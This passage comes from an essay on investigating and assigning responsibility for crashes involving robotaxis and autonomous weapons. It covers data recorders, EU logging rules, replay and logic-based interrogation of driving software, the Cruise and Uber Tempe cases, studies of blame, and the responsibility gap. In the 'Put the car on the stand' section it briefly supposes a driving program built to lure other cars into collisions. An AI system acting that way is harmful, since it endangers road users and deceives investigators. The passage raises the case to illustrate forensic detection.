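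The order covers the Santa Monica collision, but not the 19 school-bus violations in Austin unless there was an impact. In May NHTSA declined to require reports of near-misses because of the extra work for companies. It estimated that the existing reporting takes 19,208 hours a year, about nine full-time jobs across the industry. Defining every near-miss would be difficult, but a rule to report every illegal pass of a school bus would be clear and would add little to that total.

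The reports contain basic facts, a written account, and a statement of whether further data exist. They help the agency choose which crashes to investigate, but investigators must then ask the company for its recordings.

### The UN and Chinese recorders

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers must monitor and report how their systems perform on the road. Each vehicle must also have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which records what the automated driving system did and when it was in control.

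The forum adopted the rules in two forms: a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a technical regulation that countries such as the United States and China can write into their own law. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley explains that the technical regulation does not automatically change American law and predicts that the United States will almost certainly not copy it.

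A DSSAD keeps a short, time-stamped entry whenever the driving system turns on or off, leaves the conditions it was designed for, or falls back to a safer state. Around a trigger such as a collision, it also saves detailed data about the car's motion and what its sensors detected, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, a summary on a website that tracks vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that the expert group working on the recorder agreed in April to require images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. The group left near-misses to a second phase.

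The simple entries may settle more disputes than the detailed data. According to TRL, a British transport research organisation, the simple entries can confirm that the system was in control, which in Britain would make the authorised company legally liable instead of the person on board. Regulators can then use the detailed data to compare what the system did with what they expected it to do.

China's recorder standard, *GB 44497-2024* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2024), took effect on 1 January 2026. It allows passenger cars to have either a Type I recorder, which saves data around particular events, or a Type II recorder, which must record throughout automated driving. Buses and heavier lorries must have Type II. A Type I recorder saves data after a collision or whenever the driving system requests braking harder than 5 m/s², so it can capture a near-miss.

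The details below come from *Intelligent and connected vehicle*, an earlier consultation draft by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and may differ in the final standard.

| Recorder | What triggers it | Period saved | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| US event data recorder, 2006 standard | Sharp change of speed, or an airbag firing | 5 seconds before | Speed, braking, throttle |
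| US event data recorder, phased in from 2028 | Same | 20 seconds before | Same, with more readings |
| UN DSSAD | Collisions and other set events | Images from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after | Images, vehicle motion, sensor information |
| China, Type I (draft) | Collision, or a request for hard braking | 15 seconds before to at most 5 seconds after | Images, detected objects, requested actions |
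| China, Type II (draft) | None; records continuously | At least 8 hours | Same as Type I |

The Chinese draft covers much more of the list of six than the American event data recorder, which shows that a car braked but not what it detected. The draft requires space for at least nine detected objects, with their positions and speeds recorded ten times a second, and it requires four images a second. It also covers the steering, speed or braking that the system requested, and any request for a driver to take over.

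But the draft asks only for the most probable type of each object. If the software gave a shape a 55% chance of being a bin and a 45% chance of being a child, the recorder would save it as a bin. The draft lists neither predicted paths nor rejected options. It does not mention messages to remote staff, such as the prompt that the agent in Novi answered with "No" before a Waymo car passed a school bus. It requires the version number of the recorder's software but not that of the driving software.

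Triggers based on hard braking can also miss the worst kind of failure. A car that never notices a child will not brake, and hitting the child may not change the car's speed enough to count as a collision, so a Type I recorder might save no detailed data about the crash. A car that drives smoothly past a stopped school bus would not set off either trigger. Continuous recording would capture both events, but somebody would have to retrieve the data before the recorder overwrote them.

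*A Model for the Design of Automated Vehicle Event Data Recorders* (2025) argues that existing standards, including the American and UN rules on event data recorders, do not meet the detailed needs of automated driving. Developers often save far more than the law requires because they need the data to improve their systems. NHTSA asked Waymo for planned paths and predicted movements, which no event data recorder would contain. A legal minimum matters most when a company has not kept such data or would rather not have it.

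### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets logging rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the systems in use. Under Article 19, the provider, usually the developer, must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

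The articles set no recording window or number of readings per second. They specify which data to log only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that stand-alone systems already on the market will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

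Even then, the three articles will not apply directly to cars. The Act leaves vehicles to the EU's vehicle-approval laws and requires the European Commission to take some of the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. These include Article 12 but not Articles 19 and 26. European investigators of a robotaxi crash will therefore depend mainly on vehicle rules, including those on the DSSAD. The July amendment gave similar treatment to machinery, which includes many robots.

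The Act's list of high-risk police systems includes tools that assess the reliability of evidence or the risk that a person will offend, but it does not mention machines that decide when to use force. A police robot could still be high-risk because it identifies people by their faces. Its log might therefore show how it identified a man but not why it fired at him.

The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so what an autonomous weapon records depends on national rules and the armed forces' own practice. Such records can be valuable, as when the Aegis data disproved the *Vincennes* crew's report that Iran Air flight 655 was descending.

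### Running the event again

Counterfactual replay reruns a recorded event in simulation with one fact or one piece of software changed. It could help show whether the girl in Santa Monica would have escaped injury if the car had approached at 15 mph.

The investigator first obtains the software, map and settings the car was using, then runs the software on the recorded sensor data without changing anything. The software should brake at the same moment as it did on the street. If it brakes a third of a second earlier, the reconstruction is missing something, perhaps the delay caused by other work the car's computer was doing, and any further results would be unreliable.

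Next, the investigator lowers the car's speed to 15 mph for the last two seconds. The car ends up about six feet further back, so the recorded images no longer match what its cameras would have recorded. The simulator must create new images, or bypass the cameras and give the software the position of everything around the car. The simulation also needs an assumption about how other people would have behaved. The girl might have run exactly as before, or she might have seen the slower car and stopped.

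The investigator then repeats the test with different assumptions about the girl's movements, the grip of the road and the brakes. If the slower car misses her in 95 of 100 plausible runs, her injury probably depended on the speed, but if it misses her in only 55, the evidence is weak. A single polished animation can hide this uncertainty, and playing it in slow motion adds bias.

A small error in a simulation can reverse its result. In the earlier invented example comparing drivers, the automated car that approaches at 17 mph hits the pedestrian at about 7 mph if it brakes at 7 m/s². If the simulation uses 8.5 m/s² instead, the car stops just short. Investigators can check the braking figure by testing the same model of car on a similar road, but they have no similar test for how a frightened nine-year-old would react.

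If a replay uses later software and the car brakes in time, the update may have fixed the fault. But the result does not show what the original car would have done at a lower speed, nor does it prove that engineers could have produced the update before the crash. To test the original car, an expert needs the version it was running, and the developer may no longer have a working copy. Regulators should therefore require companies to preserve the software after a serious crash, because a version number is not enough to run it again.

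### Putting the car on the stand

Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, propose using logic to question a driving program much as a lawyer would question a witness. Their method can cover a range of situations at once, whereas a replay tests only one.

In one example, a self-driving car reaches a junction where another car has the right of way. Its log records that the other car is signalling a right turn, and it moves forward. The other car goes straight on and they collide. A careful program might have moved forward because it predicted that the other car would turn, but a reckless program, or one designed to cause crashes for insurance money, might have moved forward too. The researchers use two questions to tell these programs apart.

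| Type of program | Might it have stayed still if the signal had been different? | Would it have waited if it had arrived first and the other car was not signalling a turn? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Yes | No |
| Impatient | No | No |
| Designed to cause crashes | No | Yes, to lure the other car into its path |

The investigator starts with the log, which the software turns into a list of exact statements, such as "the other car's position is 1.376" and "its signal is right". To ask about other situations, the investigator loosens a statement, for example by allowing any position from 1.0 to 1.5. A technique called symbolic execution traces the paths that the driving program could take in those situations and expresses them as a logical formula. A second program, called a solver, then checks a statement of this form:

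(situation and program) → behaviour

For a "would" question, the solver checks whether the behaviour occurs in every situation in the range, and gives the investigator a counterexample if it does not. For a "might" question, it looks for one situation in which the behaviour occurs. The solver covers every position between 1.0 and 1.5, whereas an expert who replayed 1,000 of them could still miss the one that made the car move. The method can also find ordinary bugs outside the trained part of the system, because it examines the program's code as it runs.

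Judson and colleagues limit these questions to what the car would decide. They hold the outside world fixed from the chosen moment, so their method might prove that a car would have braked for the girl, but finding out whether it would have stopped in time requires a replay or a calculation.

The method also requires access to the program and a lot of computing power. The demonstration used a trained car in simulated traffic, and a commercial driving system with millions or billions of learned numbers would be far harder to analyse. The analysis starts from what the car perceived. If the car wrongly perceived the other car as signalling, the log would contain that error, and only video or another witness could reveal it.

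Replay and logic may both fail to produce a reason that a person can understand, because a trained system's saved numbers may not correspond to a thought such as "that is only a shadow". Judson and colleagues avoid this problem by inferring a program's purpose from its pattern of behaviour. Courts infer people's purposes in much the same way, because nobody can replay a driver's thoughts.

The pattern of test results is often enough for a court. If a car brakes for children in every test except those where a child in dark clothes stands beside a dark vehicle, the court knows what failed and can ask why the developer missed it. But several explanations may fit the same pattern. Some driving systems can describe their decisions in words, but the description is another output of the system and may not match the actual cause. An account by the company's engineers is still an interpretation, and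 they have an interest in its conclusions.

The company that holds the car's log can hand over only part of it, supply the wrong software version or describe the event misleadingly, even if the researchers are right that "while the human can lie, the car cannot".

### What Cruise told regulators

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but still hit her, then stopped. With her trapped underneath, it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

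Cruise had video of all this, as well as data that Exponent, an engineering firm it hired, later used to work out what had gone wrong. The system had misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, so it tried to move out of traffic instead of staying where it was. A side camera had captured the woman's legs, but the software did not keep track of her. The collision happened very quickly and may have been difficult to avoid, but pulling over was a separate decision, made after the car had stopped.

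Cruise staff met officials from several agencies the next day and played the video, but did not tell them that the car had dragged the woman. A review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that the staff had hoped officials would see the dragging in the video for themselves. Internet problems may have prevented some officials from seeing the video properly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it only the part up to the first stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise also gave journalists a version that ended before the dragging, and its first written reports to NHTSA left the dragging out.

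The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company soon halted operations nationwide. It later agreed to pay $112,500 to settle a case with California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA for omitting the dragging from its crash reports. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine, in a deal that let it avoid prosecution if it met certain conditions. Quinn Emanuel had blamed poor leadership and bad judgment but had not found that staff set out to deceive regulators.

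The three payments came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company backed by General Motors. Losing its permits cost Cruise far more, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The car had recorded the dragging, so a better recorder would not have prevented the failure. But the case shows why recorders need to continue after an impact. The Chinese draft lets a recorder stop when the collision event ends, even if that is well before the five-second limit, so it could miss a car moving off again. The UN rule's seven seconds of images after the trigger would be more likely to show that movement.

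NHTSA's order still relies on the company's written account. The company must update its report if important new information emerges, but it has until the 15th of the following month to do so. The agency could instead require the complete video with the five-day report for any crash that injures a pedestrian. It would then have to protect the injured person's privacy, but it would not depend on a conversation or a video call to learn what happened.

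### Who holds the data?

Under the US Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in an event data recorder belong to the vehicle's owner or lessee. Others generally need consent or a court order to access the data, except for federal safety investigations and emergency medical care. This protects a driver from an insurer downloading the data without permission. But a robotaxi's owner is usually the company under investigation, and the Act gives an injured pedestrian no special right to see the record.

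An injured person can sue and ask the court to make the company hand over its data, but that takes time and money. The two sides may also disagree about whether the data still exist, as they did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. If a company loses electronic evidence, a federal judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the company only after finding that the company meant to keep it from the other side. That intent is hard to prove when a system overwrites old files automatically.

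The UN rules are meant to make the data easier to obtain. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* explains that manufacturers must make DSSAD data retrievable through a connection that follows a public standard, whether the data are on the vehicle or elsewhere. Sidley adds that manufacturers must use standard formats and supply the information needed to interpret the data. An outside expert could then read the file without relying on the company's engineers, but would still need a legal right to obtain it.

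China is giving courts and police more direct powers to obtain records. In September 2026 its Supreme People's Court said that judges may order manufacturers, operators and others to produce true and complete records when needed to find the cause of a crash, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide. A draft traffic law would let police obtain the data during their investigation. Under the draft, a manufacturer that disputes a traffic violation committed while the automated system was on would have to prove that the system was not responsible, which would give it a good reason to keep complete records.

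Investigators who have access to a log still need a way to check that it is genuine. Within hours of a crash, the company could send the regulator a digital fingerprint of the log, a short code calculated from the file. Even a small change to the file would produce a different code. The fingerprint would make later editing easy to detect without revealing the log's contents, but it would not show that the original log was complete.

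More complete records also mean more surveillance. A robotaxi outside a school films children who have nothing to do with a crash, and police have already asked robotaxi companies for footage to help solve unrelated crimes. A Type II recorder that saved four images a second for eight hours, as the Chinese draft requires, would hold 115,200 images. A fleet of 3,000 cars with these recorders would hold almost 350 million at any time. In comments to NHTSA on the American recorder rule, an engineering group proposed locking the data with encrypted digital keys, and an anonymous commenter wanted clear limits on third-party access.

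Recorders can reduce the intrusion by overwriting uneventful drives and keeping only the recordings around an event. But a school district may not complain about an illegal pass until days later, after the recorder has overwritten the recording. Cars could keep a small amount of data about each encounter with a school bus, such as the car's speed and whether the stop arm was out, without keeping images of the children.

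Collision records need to last much longer than the six months in the AI Act, which would be too short for many lawsuits. In California an injured adult generally has two years to sue, and for a child the two years normally start at 18. The girl in Santa Monica was nine, so a court could need the car's data, and a computer that can still run its software, more than a decade after the crash.

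## Does it make sense to blame the person supervising the machine?

A car's records can show when an alert sounded and when the person on board touched the brake, but a court must still decide whether that person deserves blame for acting too late. Blaming supervisors is fair only if they knew or should have known that the machine was about to cause harm, had some means of stopping it, and had enough time to do so. A safety driver who sees a child half a second before impact knows about the danger and has a brake pedal, but has too little time to use it.

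People can also lose the chance to act through their own fault. A driver who has fallen asleep cannot brake, but a court can blame him for setting off after a night without rest. Disputes about supervisors often concern this kind of fault, because many who react too late had stopped watching some time earlier.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle, a self-driving Volvo SUV, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a main road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the crash.

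| Time before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Approaches at about 45 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 s | Detects Herzberg but classes her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.6 to 1.2 s | Reclassifies her several times, including as an unknown object and a bicyclist | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Identifies an imminent collision but does not brake hard | Still looking down |
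| About 1 s | Still does not brake hard | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 s | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

Whenever the software changed Herzberg's classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it never detected that she was crossing. Uber had also designed the system not to brake hard if braking could only soften a crash, not prevent it, and to rely on the safety driver instead. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, that system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations.

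When Vasquez looked up, the car was less than 60 feet, or about a second, from Herzberg. It would be unfair to blame her for anything she did after that, but she had been looking down for the previous five seconds. A driver at 45 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about 195 feet, a distance the car covers in roughly three seconds. Someone who noticed Herzberg three seconds before the impact could therefore have stopped, if she was visible by then in the light of the street lamps. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

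Phone records showed Vasquez was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it and had been looking at work messages on another phone. The case never went to trial, so no jury decided between the two accounts.

The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing failures by Uber, including poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers. Uber had done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The company could review video of its safety drivers but rarely did. It had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and its self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan, as Fortune (2019) reported.

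In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor, Sheila Polk, announced she had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* explains that the felony could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

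Vasquez deserved some blame, since watching the road was her job and she could have put the phone away. But Uber's managers also met the conditions for blame. They knew or should have known that people lose concentration, they could have kept a second operator in the car, and they had months to decide. A prosecutor may have had good legal reasons for charging only Vasquez, but her conviction is a poor guide to how responsibility should be divided.

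### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to people in Vasquez's position. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the technology and its makers, even if that person had little control.

One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Avery recounts in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* that a faulty device made the autopilot disconnect, and that the airline had already been replacing the device on other aircraft. The pilots then made a series of fatal errors, and the public mostly blamed them. They had more than four minutes between the disconnection and the crash, far longer than Vasquez had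 after looking up, but they could not make use of that time because they did not understand what the aircraft was doing.

Avery points out that Elish's evidence is anecdotal. Elish's examples also cannot show how much blame the pilots deserved, and blaming someone is unjust only if they get more than their share. Experiments can test this more directly by keeping the mistake the same and changing who makes it.

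### Whom do people blame when control is shared?

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked people about stories in which a car with two drivers, one in charge and one monitoring, killed a pedestrian. Each driver could be a human or a machine. When the main driver was on a safe course and the monitor wrongly swerved into the pedestrian, participants blamed the monitor, with no significant difference between human and machine monitors.

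In other stories, the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the monitor failed to step in. Participants blamed the human more than the machine in these cases, by about 17 points out of 100 in the first study, which had 786 participants. A machine that was the main driver received an average of 68 points of blame when another machine was monitoring it, but only 57 when a human was, although it had made the same mistake. Participants had rated humans and machines as equally competent, so a belief that machines are less able does not explain the gap.

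The difference disappeared in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. The main result appeared again in the journal version, which was based on almost 5,000 respondents, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*. This result does not contradict the finding that judges put more fault on a self-driving taxi than on a human driver, because nobody in that taxi was sharing control.

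In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) varied how able the human was to step in, which Awad and colleagues had not done. They told 250 people about a car that had driven itself for a long time and then suddenly signalled its driver to take over. The driver failed to do so, and the car crashed. Depending on the version, the driver had been watching the road, using the car's entertainment system, or daydreaming about dinner or holiday plans.

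Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to prevent the crash, but still blamed them about 10 points more than attentive ones. This is reasonable when the driver chose to read the news, but participants blamed drivers whose minds had wandered about as much. People have much less control over daydreaming, especially when they have nothing to do for a long time. Participants also did not shift blame to the manufacturer when the driver was less able to act.

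Avery looked at handoffs, in which a machine passes control to a person before something goes wrong. In his first study, 30 Americans eligible for jury service read 16 accident reports and rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the human driver) to 100 (definitely the AI). He varied how often the person normally drove, how difficult the situation was and how soon the accident followed the handoff. The average rating was 12.5, and it stayed below 28 in every version. When he asked new groups to compare the driver with the AI's developers or with the company, the averages were 12.5 and 15.4.

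Avery calls this "fumble bias", but his first study does not prove that the answers were biased. In some of the reports, the person had been driving for at least half an hour when the accident happened, which makes them the obvious one to blame. The scale also forced participants to blame one party less if they blamed the other more.

His second study has a better comparison. He told 130 people about a judge who set bail at $40,000 on the advice of an expert, where $5,000 would have been more usual. The expert was a human for half of them and an AI for the rest. On a scale where 50 meant equal fault and lower numbers meant more fault for the judge, the average was 46.8 with the human expert and 37.6 with the AI. The judge had done the same thing in both versions, so participants treated the machine's involvement as a reason to blame the judge more.

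In a follow-up with 80 people, Avery explained to half of them that handoffs put the recipient at a disadvantage. Their average was 49.4, compared with 38.3 for the rest. This suggests that expert evidence about supervision could help a jury. But Avery told them plainly that handoffs set people up for failure, so some participants may have just given the answer they thought was expected. The follow-up also concerned bail, where a judge has time to think, and a jury might respond differently to a car crash.

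### How quickly can people take over?

Measurements of how quickly real people react give a court a better basis for judgment than intuition. In 2019, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People were slower when holding a device or looking at something other than the road. They were quicker when the situation was urgent, the warning used sound or vibration, or they had already practised.

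At 45 mph, a car travels about 180 feet in 2.7 seconds. An average also hides the slow responses that matter most for safety. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers could take over when they felt ready, and they took about 2 to 26 seconds to do so. They were in no danger, so some of the delay was probably caution. But even a driver who grabs the wheel in two seconds may not know what is happening around the car.

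Most of these experiments measure how quickly people respond to a warning, but a system that has failed to recognize a hazard may not give one. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact. Vasquez would have had to notice the danger herself, which is hard for someone who has watched a machine drive well for weeks. If a system needs help once every 1,000 hours, a supervisor working eight-hour shifts will go an average of 125 shifts between emergencies. Making the system more reliable lengthens the wait and makes it harder to stay alert.

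*Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* reports that, from 2015 to August 2025, distracted driving accounted for 28.7% of contributing factors in crashes involving partly automated cars, compared with 9.8% for other vehicles. The data come from news stories, though, and reporters may look harder for a distracted driver when the car had automation. If so, part of the difference reflects the "moral crumple zone", the tendency to blame a human for an automated system's failure.

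### Patriot crews in 2003

Soldiers have supervised fast machines for decades. Patriot is an American missile system whose computer classifies the objects its radar detects. The crew can approve each launch or set the system to fire automatically unless they stop it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March a battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado as a missile designed to home in on radar. The Tornado was returning to its base and did not answer the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. British investigators found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired believing they were defending themselves. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as it changed course. Their training had focused on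 recognising threats and had done little to prepare them for false alarms.

This crew had the power to refuse and more time than Vasquez had after looking up, but they lacked a good reason to doubt the computer. Most of what they knew about the object came from the same system that had misclassified it. An advisory board to the Pentagon reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the system's software. A soldier who follows that training has a good defense against a charge of carelessness, unless there was some other sign that the object was a plane.

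The crew in the other incident had even less opportunity to object. On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the radar had shown what looked like an incoming missile, and an officer ordered the launchers to be readied in case they were needed. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready, and the crew had only seconds to stop it. The important human decisions were to choose automatic mode and to ready the launchers while it was on, and an inquiry should judge those first.

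### Can a weapon be a subordinate?

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, military law already holds commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known that the subordinates were committing or about to commit them, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

Some lawyers would extend command responsibility to machines. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) argue that a commander's relationship with software that attacks computer networks resembles the relationship with soldiers. The commander can give the software orders, restrict its targets, monitor it and withdraw it. They accept that speed can defeat this control, since a weapon might choose and attack a target within nanoseconds, before anybody could read its report. But they add that a reasonable commander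 would not deploy an untested weapon, or one they could not control or reliably predict.

Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, replies that controlling a tool is different from commanding people. Soldiers have common sense and can fear punishment, while a commander can only reprogram a weapon or switch it off. The doctrine also requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and a machine cannot have a guilty mind. Buchan and Tsagourias answer that commanders can be liable even when the soldier has an excuse, such as mental illness. Spadaro responds that such excuses are exceptional, whereas no weapon could form the intent that a war crime requires.

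Spadaro has the stronger argument. The idea that a reasonable commander would not deploy an unpredictable weapon is persuasive, but it concerns the commander's own decision, which a court can examine without treating the weapon as a soldier.

Her reading leaves a gap. Suppose an autonomous drone destroys an ambulance after mistaking it for a military truck, and nobody had reason to expect the error. The operator has committed no crime, so the operator's superior is not liable under the doctrine either. Spadaro argues that the first mistake puts both on notice, and that the superior may then have to stop using the drone until someone fixes it. A court applying the Rendulic rule would judge them on the reports they had at the time.

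Even then, the International Criminal Court might not convict. If the drone makes this mistake with one ambulance in 50, an operator who launches it again is in much the same position as the sentry who gambled that the man with the pipe was a fighter.

Jenks and Roff, in *AI Enabled Weapons*, think commanders cannot meet the "should have known" test when AI systems carry out many tasks during a mission. They propose "acquisition accountability", which would hold the officials who review and approve a weapon responsible for checking it properly. If the weapon's later violations were foreseeable, those officials would face criminal liability instead of the commander. Armed forces would also have to train people widely enough for other commanders to judge whether a colleague had used the weapon reasonably.

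This would place responsibility on people who have months to run tests. But what is foreseeable also depends on where the weapon is used. If officials approve a system for the open sea and a commander switches it on in a harbour full of fishing boats, the commander should answer for the result.

### The Minab school strike

The American-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026 raised the same questions on a much larger scale. Maven, an AI targeting system made by the American company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at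 fault, as Outlook India reports in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but someone could have had longer to check the school, because many people can work at once and some may have prepared targets weeks earlier. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Without them, outsiders cannot tell who approved the target, how long that person had or what the system showed them, so it is too early to say whether they deserve blame.

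### When supervisors are at fault

Supervisors often decide when to switch a machine on, and they can usually take their time over it. A driver who uses a motorway system on a street full of schoolchildren, despite a warning in the manual, has been careless before any child steps in front of the car. A commander who leaves a missile battery in automatic mode beneath a route that friendly aircraft use has been careless in the same way. Because these people may be unable to stop the machine in the last second, we have good reason to expect them to take care when they switch it on.

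Liability can also encourage people to stay alert. If courts excused every lapse of attention, some safety drivers would watch the road less. But the threat of prison cannot make people concentrate better than they are able to, and employers have more effective options. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars and began to monitor operators' attention in real time. The NTSB said these changes began to address the company's failures of oversight.

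To find out whether a supervisor was careless or the job was too hard, an investigator could put 100 trained safety drivers in a simulator for a normal shift and stage the same emergency near the end. If 90 of them miss it, the employer has designed a job that most people cannot do. If only five miss it, it is much fairer to blame the driver who missed the real one. The test should use the employer's phone rules and level of supervision, and the drivers must not know that an emergency is coming.

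Britain has taken a different approach for cars that the government authorises to drive themselves. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls the person in the driving seat a "user-in-charge". Prosecutors cannot charge this person over how the car drives while its system is in control. The user remains responsible for things like insurance and must stay fit to drive. If the car needs the user to take over, it must issue a clear demand and allow enough time to respond. The immunity ends when that time runs out, but the car must still be able to deal safely with a user who does not respond.

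These rules closely match the conditions for fair blame, since the user gets a warning, a means of control and time to use it. The protection they give depends on how long the warning is. Under UN Regulation 157, a motorway system normally waits at least 10 seconds after asking the driver to take over before it starts to bring the car to a stop. This is much longer than the 2.7-second average, but shorter than the slowest drivers took in Eriksson and Stanton's study.

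The immunity does not cover safety drivers testing a system that the government has not yet authorised, so a British driver in Vasquez's position could still face prosecution. It also does not cover ordinary driver assistance, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to watch the road throughout. One reason to treat those drivers more strictly is that nobody has told them the car can drive itself. But they are also the most likely to have to take over without warning, and a court that expects them to do so instantly expects more than most drivers in the experiments could manage.

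## Does it make sense to hold developers, companies or states responsible?

Britain can excuse the person in the driving seat because its law holds a company responsible for how the car drives. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be held responsible for a machine that learns its own behaviour. The law does not always need to resolve that doubt, because it can require a company or a state to pay without finding that any individual deserves blame.

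### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in a 2004 article, and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in 2007. Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for harm only if they had some control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. A machine that learns can act in ways that its makers and users neither control nor foresee.
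3. The machine cannot be responsible, because it cannot understand blame or suffer punishment.
4. So when such a machine causes harm, there may be nobody who is responsible.

Matthias thought that society could not realistically give up these machines and traditional ideas of responsibility could not close the gap. Sparrow added the premise that an army may fight only if somebody can answer for the deaths it causes. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. He thought that if its programmers had warned the army that the aircraft might choose badly, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. He also thought it unfair to blame a commander who could not control the aircraft's choice, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

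The claim that makers cannot foresee the harm is the easiest to attack, because one can accept that responsibility requires foresight and reply that makers need only foresee the kind of harm. A company that sells fireworks knowing that one rocket in 5,000 flies sideways can be to blame for selling them, even though it cannot predict which rocket will do so or whom it will hit. Likewise, a developer can be to blame for releasing a car when it knows from tests how often the car fails to detect pedestrians.

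The reply justifies blaming the developer only when releasing the machine was unreasonable. If the tests were thorough, the known risk was tiny and the benefits were large, the developer may have done nothing wrong. But people already live with harm that is nobody's fault. Few people think it undermines morality when a brake pipe bursts because of a crack that no inspection could have found.

Johannes Himmelreich disputed the claim about control in 2019. He argued that commanders can control whether an autonomous weapon causes harm, even though they do not choose each target, and can be responsible because they are in command. His argument is convincing when the commander can restrict the weapon to an empty stretch of sea, but less so when the commander can only choose whether to switch on a system that someone else has configured.

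Daniel Tigard denied in 2021 that new technology creates a responsibility gap. He described responsibility as a flexible set of practices that can include machines to some extent. For example, people can demand an explanation of what a machine did, then correct or restrict it. This gives some reason to doubt that a machine can never be responsible, but retraining a car is very different from blaming it, and a bereaved family would probably see the retraining as maintenance.

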